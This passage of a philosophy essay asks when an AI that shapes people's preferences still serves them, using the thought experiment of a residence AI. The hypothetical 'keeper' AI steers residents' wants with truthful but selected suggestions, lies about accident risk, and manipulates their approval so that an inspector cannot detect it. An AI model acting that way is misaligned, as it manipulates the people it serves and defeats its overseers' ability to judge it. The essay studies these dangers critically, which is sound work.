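This makes it hard to apply the no-influence baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Suppose that neighbours told each other about clubs and outings before the AI arrived, and that now everyone asks the AI instead. If nobody had installed the AI, the resident would still value the coast at 10 after a year. If it is installed but doesn't mention activities, she watches films every evening and the value falls to 4. If it tells her about the choir, the value falls to 6. Telling her about the choir therefore raises her liking for the coast by 2 compared with the AI's silence, but lowers it by 4 compared with the AI's absence.

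Neither comparison is mistaken, and comparing the choir with a random suggestion, or with what a conscientious human warden would have told her, would give other figures. A rule against moving people away from the baseline has no definite meaning until someone decides what the resident could reasonably expect to hear, which is a moral question about the adviser's duties. A doctor who doesn't mention a treatment to her patient has failed him, because he relies on her to, whereas a stranger sitting opposite him on a train who doesn't mention it has done nothing to him. The residents depend on the AI much as patients depend on a doctor, so its silence about the sailing club needs a justification too, although a good one may exist, since it cannot tell everyone everything.

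### Repairs to the rule

A defender of the belief-only rule can say that foreseeing a change is different from intending it. A teacher who lends a pupil a novel may foresee that it will make him restless at home, but she lends it because it is good. This distinction explains how a steward and a keeper could say the same sentence about the choir and act differently in saying it. To test for the difference, suppose both AIs learn that the choir is about to start touring coastal towns, which will make singers want more trips. A keeper that recommended the choir to save a vehicle would stop recommending it, whereas a steward that recommended it because the resident was lonely would continue.

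An auditor who could change an AI's predictions might run this test. But even an AI that passes it still has a lot of control over what she comes to want. If singing and sailing would relieve her loneliness equally well, the AI must still mention one of them first, and it can predict the effect of that choice. Unintended changes can also be as large as intended ones. And if its training rewarded it for her later satisfaction, it may have learned to favour suggestions that make her easier to satisfy, even if it doesn't represent that as a goal.

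Another repair is to let the AI answer only what she asks. That would keep her in charge of the subject and prevent a year of unprompted talk about the garden. It also fits Farbod Akhlaghi's view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. MacDonald and Duarte d′Almeida, in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, object that the right Akhlaghi proposes covers some choices it shouldn't and misses some it should. But they agree that interfering in such choices, even by rational persuasion, is justified less often than people assume.

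An AI that only answers the questions a person asks still chooses which truths she hears. "What could I do on Thursdays?" may have forty true answers, and the AI picks the perhaps five that she will consider. Its answers also influence what she asks next. The restriction also prevents the AI from warning her about a danger she has never heard of, since she can't ask about it. If designers make an exception for important news, the AI has to decide what is important.

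The AI could instead disclose its prediction, for example that people like her who join the choir usually care less about the coast a year later. This removes the secrecy and lets her refuse a change she would hate, however much her agreement would count if she accepted. It would also expose a keeper that had been relying on her ignorance. But Paul's point about testimony limits how she can use the forecast, which tells her that she will probably care less about the coast but not what it will be like to be that person. Telling her that she will probably be glad she joined might not help her choose either, because the same may be equally true of the sailing club.

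A more capable adviser could also predict how she would react to each honest phrasing of the forecast, and choose the one that led to its goal. Warnings about manipulative tactics, like those that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* proposes, would do little against an adviser that had only made a sound suggestion.

Choosing the order at random would prevent the AI from using order to steer her. If a coin decides which activity she hears about first, her chance of becoming a sailor is 45 per cent, halfway between 20 and 70, and nobody has chosen the result. But someone still chooses what goes on the list. If it contains four indoor activities and one at the coast, she will hear about an indoor one first four times in five. The shuffling must also come after the AI has written its answer, because an AI given facts in random order may rearrange them, as the models tested by Giannouris and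 colleagues did. Some information, such as a fire warning, has to come first and so can't be shuffled.

Independent advisers offer better protection, at least for beliefs. Suppose the prosecutor's evidence incriminates 60 defendants, half of them guilty, and a defence lawyer can order further tests on them. If she is as cunning as the prosecutor, she will order a test that identifies only two of the guilty and is inconclusive for everyone else. That leaves 28 guilty defendants among 58, or 48 per cent, so the judge acquits all 58. But the prosecutor can then order another test on those 58. As long as the judge is uncertain about anyone, one side or the other can gain from more evidence, so the contest can settle only when the judge knows who is guilty, even if neither lawyer is impartial.

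Rival advisers reach no such stopping point when they influence wants. If one AI promotes the choir and another the sailing club, the resident may learn every relevant fact about both, but no fact settles whether she should become a singer or a sailor. She gains alternatives, and a single keeper can no longer stop her from considering the coast by never mentioning it. But the adviser that better predicts her and its rival's next remark still has an advantage. The advisers also may not be very independent. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three companies all shifted people's value priorities in much the same direction.

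### What foresight changes

Suppose a neighbour tells the resident about the choir without foreseeing the effect, and she gradually loses interest in the coast. Nobody would accuse him of shaping her wants. An AI that says the same words to make her lose interest has shaped them, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that the choir does meet on Thursdays, because it used that true belief to change what she wants. The belief-only rule classifies influence by what the AI says, so it treats the AI and the neighbour alike.

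Leading her to the choir with truths still differs from dulling her liking while she slept. To join the choir, she has to go to a rehearsal and find that she enjoys it. If she hates it, she can leave, and if she stays, the singing gives her some reason for her new attachment. Dulling her liking overnight would give her no experience to judge and nothing to leave. The difference remains even if the AI was certain that she would stay, just as a man still chooses his meal in a restaurant when his wife knows exactly what he will order.

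So foresight does not erase the moral difference between informing someone and altering what she wants, but it does make the belief-only rule unsafe. The rule still excludes forged accident figures and secret conditioning, so it is worth keeping. It gives much less protection against an AI that has searched a million truthful conversations for one that ends with her at home. Her freedom to leave the choir is a weak safeguard if the AI suggested the choir because it knew she wouldn't leave. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine what else the AI could truthfully have told her and why it didn't.

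## Does approval still count when the AI has shaped the person who gives it?

An inspector could ask the residents what they think of the result instead of examining everything the AI might have said. Suppose the AI proposes to stop running its vehicle to the coast, and the residents agree. Their approval could give the AI permission, so that stopping the trips wrongs nobody. It could also be evidence that the residents will be better off, since people usually have a fair idea of what suits them.

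Approval can serve as permission without being good evidence that the person will benefit, and vice versa. A patient who agrees to a foolish operation permits the surgeon to perform it, though his agreement is poor evidence that it will help him. If an operation helped all three of a patient's brothers, that is some evidence that it would help him too, but the surgeon still needs his agreement. An AI that shapes the people who approve of it can therefore undermine their approval as permission or as evidence, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

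### Approval as evidence

An inspector visits a residence and thinks it is equally likely to be run by a steward or a keeper. She knows from other residences that people approve of a steward 80 per cent of the time and of an ordinary keeper 20 per cent of the time. But a keeper that can change people's attitudes can raise its approval to 95 per cent.

| | Approve | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people living with a steward | 80 | 20 |
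| 100 people living with an ordinary keeper | 20 | 80 |
| 100 people living with a keeper that can change their attitudes | 95 | 5 |

If all keepers are of the ordinary kind, 80 of every 100 people who approve live with a steward. Hearing a resident approve should therefore raise the inspector's estimate that she has found a steward from 50 to 80 per cent. In the form of Bayes's rule, the calculation is

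(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If all keepers can change attitudes, the same approval gives

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.4 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46

Approval now counts slightly against the AI, and a complaint would be more reassuring. Of the 25 people who object, 20 live with a steward, so one complaint raises the chance that the AI is a steward to 80 per cent. Approval from more people doesn't help either. If 20 residents answer independently and all approve, the chance that they live with a steward falls to about 3 per cent. A keeper that understood this would aim for 80 per cent approval, the same rate a steward gets, and the inspector would then learn nothing by asking.

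This also hurts an honest steward. If only half of all keepers can change attitudes, approval leaves the inspector 58 per cent confident instead of 80, even though the steward has done nothing to its residents. To raise that confidence, the steward would need to show that it cannot shape their answers, or offer other evidence, such as their health or how they lived before it arrived.

A keeper could also reach 95 per cent approval by lying, but the inspector could then correct the lies and ask the residents again. If approval dropped to 20 per cent once they knew the truth, their answers would again help her tell a keeper from a steward. Correcting false beliefs would not help her if the keeper had changed the standard the residents judge by.

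### Approval as permission

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that consent has power because autonomy is valuable. If a person's agreement made no difference to what others may do with her belongings, she would not really own them and would have much less control over her life. Lawyers and doctors usually treat consent as valid if the person is informed, competent to decide and not coerced.

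The deceived resident fails the first of these conditions. She agrees to end the trips because she thinks the risk of an accident is 15 per cent, when it is 2 per cent. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies the common view that ignorance and false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy. If he is right, the problem with her consent may be what the AI did to her rather than her ignorance itself.

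The resident whose liking the AI dulled seems to meet all three conditions. She knows the true risk, understands what she is giving up, and nobody has threatened her. The only thing she doesn't know is that the AI changed what she wanted. If the inspector tells her, she may say that this disturbs her but she still doesn't want to go. She would then be fully informed, but her agreement would seem hardly better than before.

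Information can also not be enough in less extreme cases. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that people may be unable to resist a social robot's influence even when they understand it, much as filmgoers grow attached to characters they know are fictional. They describe how the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so distressed that the company posted suicide prevention information, and it later restored the feature for existing users.

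The resident also seems competent. She can understand her options, compare them and explain her choice. If having a taste that someone else produced made her incompetent, most people would be incompetent to make everyday choices, such as what to eat.

If something is wrong with her consent, it must be where her preferences came from. Manufactured consent is agreement that exists because the party who needs it produced the attitudes behind it. A keeper can manufacture consent with a false belief or with a new preference, but the usual conditions for valid consent rule out only the false belief. A further condition would have to specify which origins spoil consent. It can't require that a person's preferences have no outside causes, since everyone's preferences have some.

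### Sour grapes

Much of the philosophical work on this problem concerns people who come to want only what they can have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit his options. Elster thought it unjust to deny the fox grapes on the ground that he doesn't want them, because he stopped wanting them only when he found he couldn't have them.

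Elster contrasted this unconscious adjustment with "character planning", in which someone deliberately shapes her wants to suit her circumstances. A resident with a bad knee might plan in this way by taking up gardening because she knows she will never manage the cliff path again. Another resident with a bad knee might adjust unconsciously and begin to say that the coast was always overrated. Elster observed that people who adapt unconsciously tend to belittle what they can't have, and to adjust more than they need to, while those who plan can learn to value what they do have.

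Enoch adds that to tell whether a preference has adapted, we have to compare the same options before and after. If the road to the coast is closed and a resident chooses the garden over television, she may just be choosing the better of what is left. Her preference has adapted only if she would now choose the garden over the coast even if the road were open. Enoch also points out that consent is often to one thing rather than another. If a keeper offers the residents a choice between gardening and television, their agreement to gardening doesn't give it permission to close the road, even if it has changed nobody's preferences.

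It is harder to say why character planning should be acceptable and sour grapes suspect. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, rejects the idea that being conscious makes the difference, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without planning and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. He proposes that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it explains the person's preference but would stop doing so if she knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Viewers think they want ice cream for its taste. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

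Covertness may not be a defect at all. *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner 2011) replies that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Colburn's test also seems to miss the case that matters most here. If an AI has reduced the resident's capacity to enjoy the sea, she can learn exactly what it did and remain indifferent because her capacity to enjoy it is still reduced. The AI worked in secret, but its method did not depend on secrecy. The test is better suited to the fox, who can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he admits he believes it only because they are out of reach.

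Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. Like the rule that counts only desires that fit together, this test would detect an AI's influence if the AI changed one attitude, but not if it also changed all the related ones.

### Injustice and room to decide

Enoch thinks the decisive question is whether someone wronged the person in shaping her preference. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who eats too little so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may wholeheartedly endorse doing this and want to be the kind of person who does it. Enoch thinks her endorsement may show how deep the oppression goes. He argues that because her society formed the preference by violating her rights, acting on it lacks the value that acting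 on one's own commitments normally has, and that consent based on it may lack full force.

An injustice undermines a preference only if it shapes that preference in the right way. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone in a room with a piano. If the prisoner comes to love playing, the love is still his own, because the wrong done to him is incidental to it. How much an injustice undermines a preference also depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

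On this account, the AI that dulled the resident's liking while she slept clearly wronged her by interfering with her mind without permission, and her agreement to end the trips resulted from that wrong. Lies are treated similarly. Enoch's example is a music lover who turns to philosophy because someone lied about her prospects as a musician, and who then lets someone take her instruments. He thinks her consent may be defective whether or not the person taking them told the lie. An innocent taker may have no way of knowing about the lie, whereas a keeper knows what it did.

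*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't end the persecution alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to prefer working with them. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices are any less his own.

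Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's account is circular. He imagines a society that offers women roles caring for others and men roles pursuing their own interests. Each group comes to want, in moderation, what its roles provide. These wants are neither bad nor irrational, and all of them are satisfied. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether satisfying those wants counts in its favour. But on Enoch's account, whether the wants are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive.

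The circularity does little harm when an AI has committed a separate wrong, such as lying or tampering with a sleeping person, because we can identify that wrong without first deciding whether the resulting preferences count. It is more serious when there is no separate wrong, as when people grow up in the residence under an AI that never lies or threatens and that encourages every child to enjoy what the building offers. To judge whether the AI wronged them, we would need a view about how much say it should have had in what they came to enjoy, and we can't get that view from their contentment.

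In a later essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew looks instead at the mechanism that formed the preference. In one example, Holt has never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and from a partner. Looking after the child requires close attention, and Holt begins to see things differently. For example, imaginative play that once seemed dull becomes a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have another child, the consent is fully effective, even though injustice helped produce the preference.

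Pettigrew contrasts Holt with a woman who gives away an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Her generosity is sincere, but the threat of punishment left her little room to decide what to want. Another character agrees to dangerous surgery because everything he has read and heard taught him that an unproductive life is worthless. He had room to decide but lacked the resources, such as other ways of thinking about a good life. The pressure on him worked through a belief, which he then turned into a preference about his own life. His case shows that Pettigrew's condition applies whether an influence begins with beliefs or with preferences.

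In the residence, an AI that closed the road for a year might wrong the residents. But those who spent the year in the garden and grew to love it would have judged the garden for themselves, just as a resident who joins the choir does. If a keeper had closed the road because it foresaw that they would come to love the garden, their consent might be valid and still give the inspector very little evidence about whether the AI was serving them.

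### Contentment among deprived people

Economists and philosophers who study poverty have long distrusted reports of satisfaction. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so measures of happiness or satisfied desire understate how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, although the widows were generally more deprived.

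Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they became much less satisfied. Their contentment had evidently rested partly on a belief about what was normal, which information could correct. So a preference labelled "adaptive" can rest on ordinary ignorance, and an inspector should rule that out before concluding that anyone's values have changed.

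Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. On this approach, the inspector would ask whether a resident is happy and also whether she can travel, see friends and leave for good. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the worry as subjective well-being that is higher than the objective circumstances warrant. As with an objective list of goods, someone has to decide what the circumstances warrant.

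Sen's widows adapted to conditions that no one need have designed to make them adapt. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), was interested in rulers who benefit from such adaptation. An AI that wanted to keep its vehicle could win an open argument about the trips or keep the subject off the agenda of residents' meetings. Lukes argued that power can also work by shaping people's perceptions and preferences so that they have no grievance. A vote would not detect this, because no one would be opposed.

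Lukes could say that such people are dominated only by claiming that they have interests they do not recognise. In a later passage that Enoch quotes, he admitted that talk of false consciousness can sound "patronizing and presumptuous", but he denied that it is inherently illiberal. It is less presumptuous to attribute unrecognised interests to the resident, who wanted to see the sea until the AI intervened, than to people like Huxley's Deltas, who have no earlier wishes to appeal to.

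Isaiah Berlin reached a related conclusion about freedom. He at first described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, but later rejected that definition. Under it, if a resident wants to do ten things and can do only eight, an AI could make her completely free by removing the two wants she can't satisfy, even though she could do nothing new. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not she wants to take them.

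Philip Pettit accepted this argument and extended it. He argued that if people can't become free by adapting their wants to a closed door, they can't become free by flattering the doorkeeper either. A resident who gets her trips by staying on the AI's good side still depends on its goodwill. In Pettit's view, she is free only if the AI lacks the uncontrolled power to stop her, whether it is a steward or a keeper. Her contentment doesn't answer the complaint, which is about the AI's power over her.

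### When adapting makes sense

Some preferences that have adjusted to circumstances should still count. Everyone has limited options, and people who go on longing for the impossible are often miserable. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have rejected as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is, roughly, whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

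Enoch agrees that adapting can be wise. In one of his examples, a teenager longs to be a great composer, finds that she lacks the talent and comes to prefer a career in philosophy. He sees something irrational in the change, because the pain of wanting the impossible is a reason to get rid of the desire but has no bearing on the merits of composing. But nobody has wronged her, and he doesn't think her choice of career is any less her own.

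Bruckner's appeal to reflection faces a problem when influence has shaped the attitudes people reflect with. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. On reflection she would side with obedience, yet her reluctance may be more authentic than her wish to obey. An AI that trained a resident to disapprove of her own restlessness could get her to approve on reflection in the same way.

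The Stoics recommended adapting one's desires to circumstances as a way of life. Epictetus, who had been a slave, advised people to wish for things to happen as they do happen. His listeners could examine this advice and practise or reject it. If a master had used a drug to make a slave equally calm, the slave might have suffered just as little, but the master could not have cited that calm as proof that slavery suited the slave.

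Many disabled people rate their lives as good, but outsiders often discount this by assuming that they must have lowered their standards. Elizabeth Barnes and other philosophers have objected that this takes for granted what it needs to show, that being disabled makes a life worse. Enoch mentions research discussed by Peter Railton on people who have had a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a permanent colostomy report greater well-being than they had expected, and greater than patients with a temporary one, but they would still prefer not to have a colostomy. People can be content with their lives without giving up their old preferences, so the inspector should ask about both.

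Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She discusses preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that were formed in conditions hostile to flourishing, and that the person would probably give up in better conditions. Khader thinks many people with such preferences are bargaining sensibly for the best they can get, and she does not infer that they are incapable of governing their lives. She recommends that development workers discuss possible changes with them instead of accepting or overriding what they say.

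By this standard, losing a taste for the coast would not usually matter, because people can flourish without the sea. Losing all interest in one's family or in going outdoors might matter. Khader's last condition also suggests that an inspector could arrange for residents to spend a few months somewhere better and see whether they still want the same things. A change of mind would be informative, but if they still wanted the same things, they might always have felt that way, or the AI might have changed them too thoroughly for a few months to undo.

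Enoch insists that a defect in someone's consent is not by itself a reason to interfere with her. The defect removes one objection to interfering, but others may remain, including the difficulty of knowing what shaped her and the damage that interference can do. If a bad option is the best one she has, taking it away makes her worse off.

### Whose verdict could stand in

Cass Sunstein usually evaluates policies that steer people's choices by whether they make the choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, connect this test with the liberal tradition because it treats choosers' own judgements as authoritative. One reason to defer to those judgements is that people are uniquely placed to know whether their choices have made them better off.

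When the test can't settle a life-changing choice, Paul and Sunstein think comparing people's welfare directly might sometimes give an answer, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. The problem is worse when an AI makes the choice. If the resident would judge herself better off at the end of each of five possible futures, a keeper can pick the one that suits it best and still pass the test. To prevent this, someone has to say which version of her should judge, or who could judge in her place.

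Her earlier self has the advantage that the AI didn't produce her standards. If she refused the change when asked, the AI had no permission to make it. But her verdict stops being good evidence after a while. She had never sung in a choir or spent a summer in the garden, and a woman of 60 would not want her 20-year-old self to decide how she should spend her evenings. Letting the earlier self decide permanently would be preference lock-in.

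The resident's later self knows the new life from the inside, but the AI helped to form the standard she judges it by. Her later approval also can't give the AI permission retroactively. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient has wronged him, even though the patient may later be grateful and forgive the surgeon. Enoch does think that people can make a tainted preference their own. Someone might do this by coming to understand how the preference arose and then endorsing it, provided that her reasons for endorsing it are not also tainted. The resident would have a better chance of doing this away from the AI, with people who remember what she used to care about.

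People whom the AI has not influenced can provide better evidence. Suppose a lottery admits 100 applicants to the residence and puts another 100 on a waiting list. If 70 people on the waiting list want regular trips to the coast a year later and only 12 residents do, something about the residence has changed what people want. People on the waiting list can also say what they think of the change. But like any control group, they can't show how a particular resident would have felt outside the residence, and they may misjudge a life they have never lived, as patients do before a colostomy.

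Their verdict gives the AI no permission to change anyone, just as one person can't consent to another's surgery. We might instead ask what the resident herself would have agreed to if the AI had left her alone. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends the idea that hypothetical consent can matter morally, partly by distinguishing the value of living in accordance with one's deep commitments from the value of having the final say. Knowing what the resident would have agreed to can help show whether an arrangement fits her commitments, but it can't give her the final say, since nobody asked her.

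A person can have the final say over a later change by authorising it beforehand. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Some patients with recurring mental illness similarly ask their doctors to treat them during an episode even if they refuse at the time. A resident could likewise authorise the AI to help her lose a craving for cigarettes. She could also tell a friend not to accept any later wish to give up her right to leave unless she has first spent a month away from the AI.

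Ulysses's arrangement covered one danger and ended when the ship had passed it, and his crew, who had wax in their ears, gained nothing from keeping him tied up. An open-ended authorisation to improve a resident's preferences would have none of these features. It would let the AI decide what counted as an improvement, and each change could make her more willing to accept the next. For her authorisation to count, the AI would also have to stay out of her decision to give it. If a keeper had spent a year making her tired of her restlessness before offering to remove it, her authorisation would be manufactured consent too.

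Even when a person validly authorises an AI to change what she wants, her later approval does not establish that the change was good for her. Enoch considers people who deliberately arrange to be less autonomous later. He finds such cases complicated, but thinks these people are not fully autonomous when the time comes. If a resident freely allows an AI to make her love the garden, the AI does not wrong her by doing so. But when she later says that she has never been happier than in the garden, the inspector still needs evidence other than her praise to determine whether the change was good for her.

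## When is an AI that cultivates preferences still serving the people it changes?

If the resident's praise for the garden cannot show that the AI did her good, an inspector could compare how the AI changed her with changes that people already accept. Parents teach children to share, teachers interest pupils in poetry, therapists help people stop wanting to starve themselves, and some people pay a coach to make them like exercise. *Constructive Alignment* adds civic education and public health work against smoking. Few people object to these practices as such. If we can explain why they are acceptable, we may also learn when an AI that changes what people want is still a steward.

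### What an upbringing may close off

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Adults have rights that a child can't use yet, such as the right to choose a religion or a job, and Feinberg thought others must keep these choices open until the child grows up. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby who can't walk yet. Cutting off the baby's legs would already violate its right to walk down the street.

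Feinberg expected parents to pass on their own values "by example and precept", but he objected to an education that fits a child for only one way of life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg accepted the decision on the grounds that two more years of school made little difference to the children, while the exemption might be crucial to the sect's survival. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent, since a child who leaves school at 14 may never be able to become a doctor or an engineer.

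Millum doubts that the right to an open future can settle such disputes. If parents had to keep as many options open as possible, a father who declined to have his baby baptised would wrong her by closing off a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. If parents need only leave a reasonable range of options, we need another principle to determine what is reasonable. *No right to an open future* concludes that the child's interests, or other familiar rights, justify whatever is sound in claims about an open future.

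Feinberg derived children's rights from those of adults, but adults have no general right that others not shape their preferences. Millum therefore argues that shaping a child's preferences can't violate such a right in advance. He thinks whether changing a preference is wrong depends on how it is done. Hypnotising a man without his consent to remove his desire for whisky is wrong, while explaining to him that heavy drinking causes cancer is not. Millum also suggests that a parent who instils mistaken values may act at least as badly as one who instils false beliefs. A child who learns racial prejudice early may still be influenced by it after she has given up the racist beliefs that came with it.

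An AI could respect Feinberg's right to an open future and still raise a girl who never wants to leave the garden. She might speak three languages, have money and be able to find work anywhere. The right would protect her from a locked gate or a useless education, but not from losing interest in what lies outside.

### Learning to want something

A student who signs up for a music appreciation course is trying to change what she cares about. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), explains how this can be rational. The student suspects there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She doesn't yet love symphonies, so she acts on an idea of their worth that she knows is incomplete. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic" because it anticipates a value the person has yet to acquire. Until she acquires it, the student may also need an ordinary motive, such as a good grade, to keep listening.

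Callard's account helps explain why the student's teacher serves her. He is helping with something she has set out to do, and her dissatisfaction with her own listening gives them both a way to judge her progress. An AI that overnight dulls a resident's liking for the coast isn't helping with anything the resident set out to do.

Many acceptable changes don't begin with aspiration, though. A toddler doesn't suspect that sharing might be worthwhile, and a pupil may fall in love with the cello in a compulsory lesson. Aspiration can come later, when she practises because she wants to hear what better players hear. So a teacher can begin a change that nobody asked for, provided the pupil can make it her own or drop it.

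A keeper could also create the suspicion that starts the process. It might arrange for the resident to meet contented gardeners until she wonders what they see in gardening, and then help her find out. Her effort would be genuine, and her pleasure in the garden might be too. But the keeper would have chosen what she aspired to, possibly to save a vehicle.

### Endorsing one's own wants

Therapy and coaching usually give people wants that they approve of having. Harry Frankfurt made this kind of approval central to his account of when people act from wants that are their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), he requires a second-order desire, meaning that the person must wholeheartedly want her first-order desire to move her to act. A man who longs to stay sober and wants that longing to win meets this condition, but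 a man who gives in to a craving for drink that he hates does not.

The encyclopedia describes an objection to the idea of "identifying" with a desire. If identifying means only recognising the desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with an addiction he loathes. If it means approving of the desire, a person's bad temper is not her own unless she approves of it. A second objection is that whoever produced the desire may also have produced the approval, which is itself a second-order desire. We would then need a third-order desire to check the second-order one, and so on without end.

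Bandman describes a real case in which approval is hard to interpret. Martin, aged 14, had a cleft palate and a harelip, and his father refused surgery because he believed in mental healing. Martin agreed, perhaps wholeheartedly, but he had grown up with the father whose decision he was endorsing.

Alfred Mele invented a more extreme case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and is extremely dedicated to it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly study Ann, give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, like Ann, approves of her own devotion when she reflects on it. Frankfurt's condition gives the same result for both women, but Mele thinks Beth's devotion is not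 autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to shape her own values.

Frankfurt later accepted that if manipulators give someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she does with it. He may be right about blame, since the dean's scheme would be a poor excuse if Beth plagiarised a paper. But Beth's responsibility for her actions wouldn't mean that the dean had done her a service.

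John Christman (1991) proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she regards its history. Roughly, the desire is hers if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, and if nothing impaired her ability to reflect. A woman who loves the sea because her grandmother took her sailing can usually look back on that history with pleasure. If she learned that a company had conditioned her to crave its biscuits, she would probably be repelled.

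Whether Beth passes this test depends on when we ask her. Before the change, she would have fought the dean. Afterwards, she may deplore his methods but be glad of the result. Christman could reply that the brainwashing impaired her reflection. But she reasons as well as Ann does, so her reflection is flawed only in where its values came from, which the test was supposed to assess. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a similar burden on theories that require "procedural independence", meaning reflection free of manipulation and unacceptable social conditioning. Such theories must also explain which conditioning is unacceptable.

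Mele's condition is more useful to an inspector in that it suggests something to look for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he holds that an autonomous person must be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them as a result. An inspector who knows only that a resident approves of her love for the garden could look for signs of this ability, such as whether she has ever changed her mind about something the AI encouraged.

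### Self-determined change

Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately and that AI systems increasingly affect how those values change. Her "Value Change Problem" is the task of building systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts, and he could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommender system supplies one jazz video after another. All three end up loving jazz, so its merits can't explain why Elsa's case seems wrong and Daniel's does not.

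Ammann distinguishes these cases by the degree of self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel has a great deal of it and Elsa has very little. Finley's case is mixed, because Finley did not seek out jazz and the platform had a commercial reason to encourage compulsive viewing, but the platform applied far less pressure than the cult did. Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and accepts that it doesn't settle every case.

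An AI can also wrong people by blocking legitimate change. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it always picks the best match for his present values, he may never encounter anything that would give him new ones. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people who adopt an explicit measure of a value tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A school focused on grades, for instance, may neglect curiosity. A human recruiter may learn from an unusual applicant that the firm's criteria are too narrow, but an AI that screens applicants by those criteria will reject her before anyone sees her. Similarly, an AI that carefully served a resident's current tastes could unintentionally keep her from developing.

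Critics object that people often take on the values of a new workplace or group of friends without directing the process, and usually nobody has wronged them. They add that a change can go badly even when the person chooses every step. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him slightly more like a murderer. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next, so a series of voluntary choices could turn a gentle person into a killer.

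Some good changes can't safely be interrupted. One critic compares them to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. For example, a patient might do best in a treatment programme he can't leave for three weeks. Ammann takes this objection seriously but would rather miss some good changes than give up the requirement that people be able to interrupt them. She would therefore object to pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's say.

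Another critic thinks fundamental values shouldn't change at all, and that what Ammann calls value change is a change in preferences derived from them. The first claim is plausible for some values, since few parents would want to lose their concern for their children. But the critic admits that people don't clearly separate their fundamental values from the rest. And a child who comes to love music seems to have gained something she loves for its own sake.

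### Limits that a designer could write down

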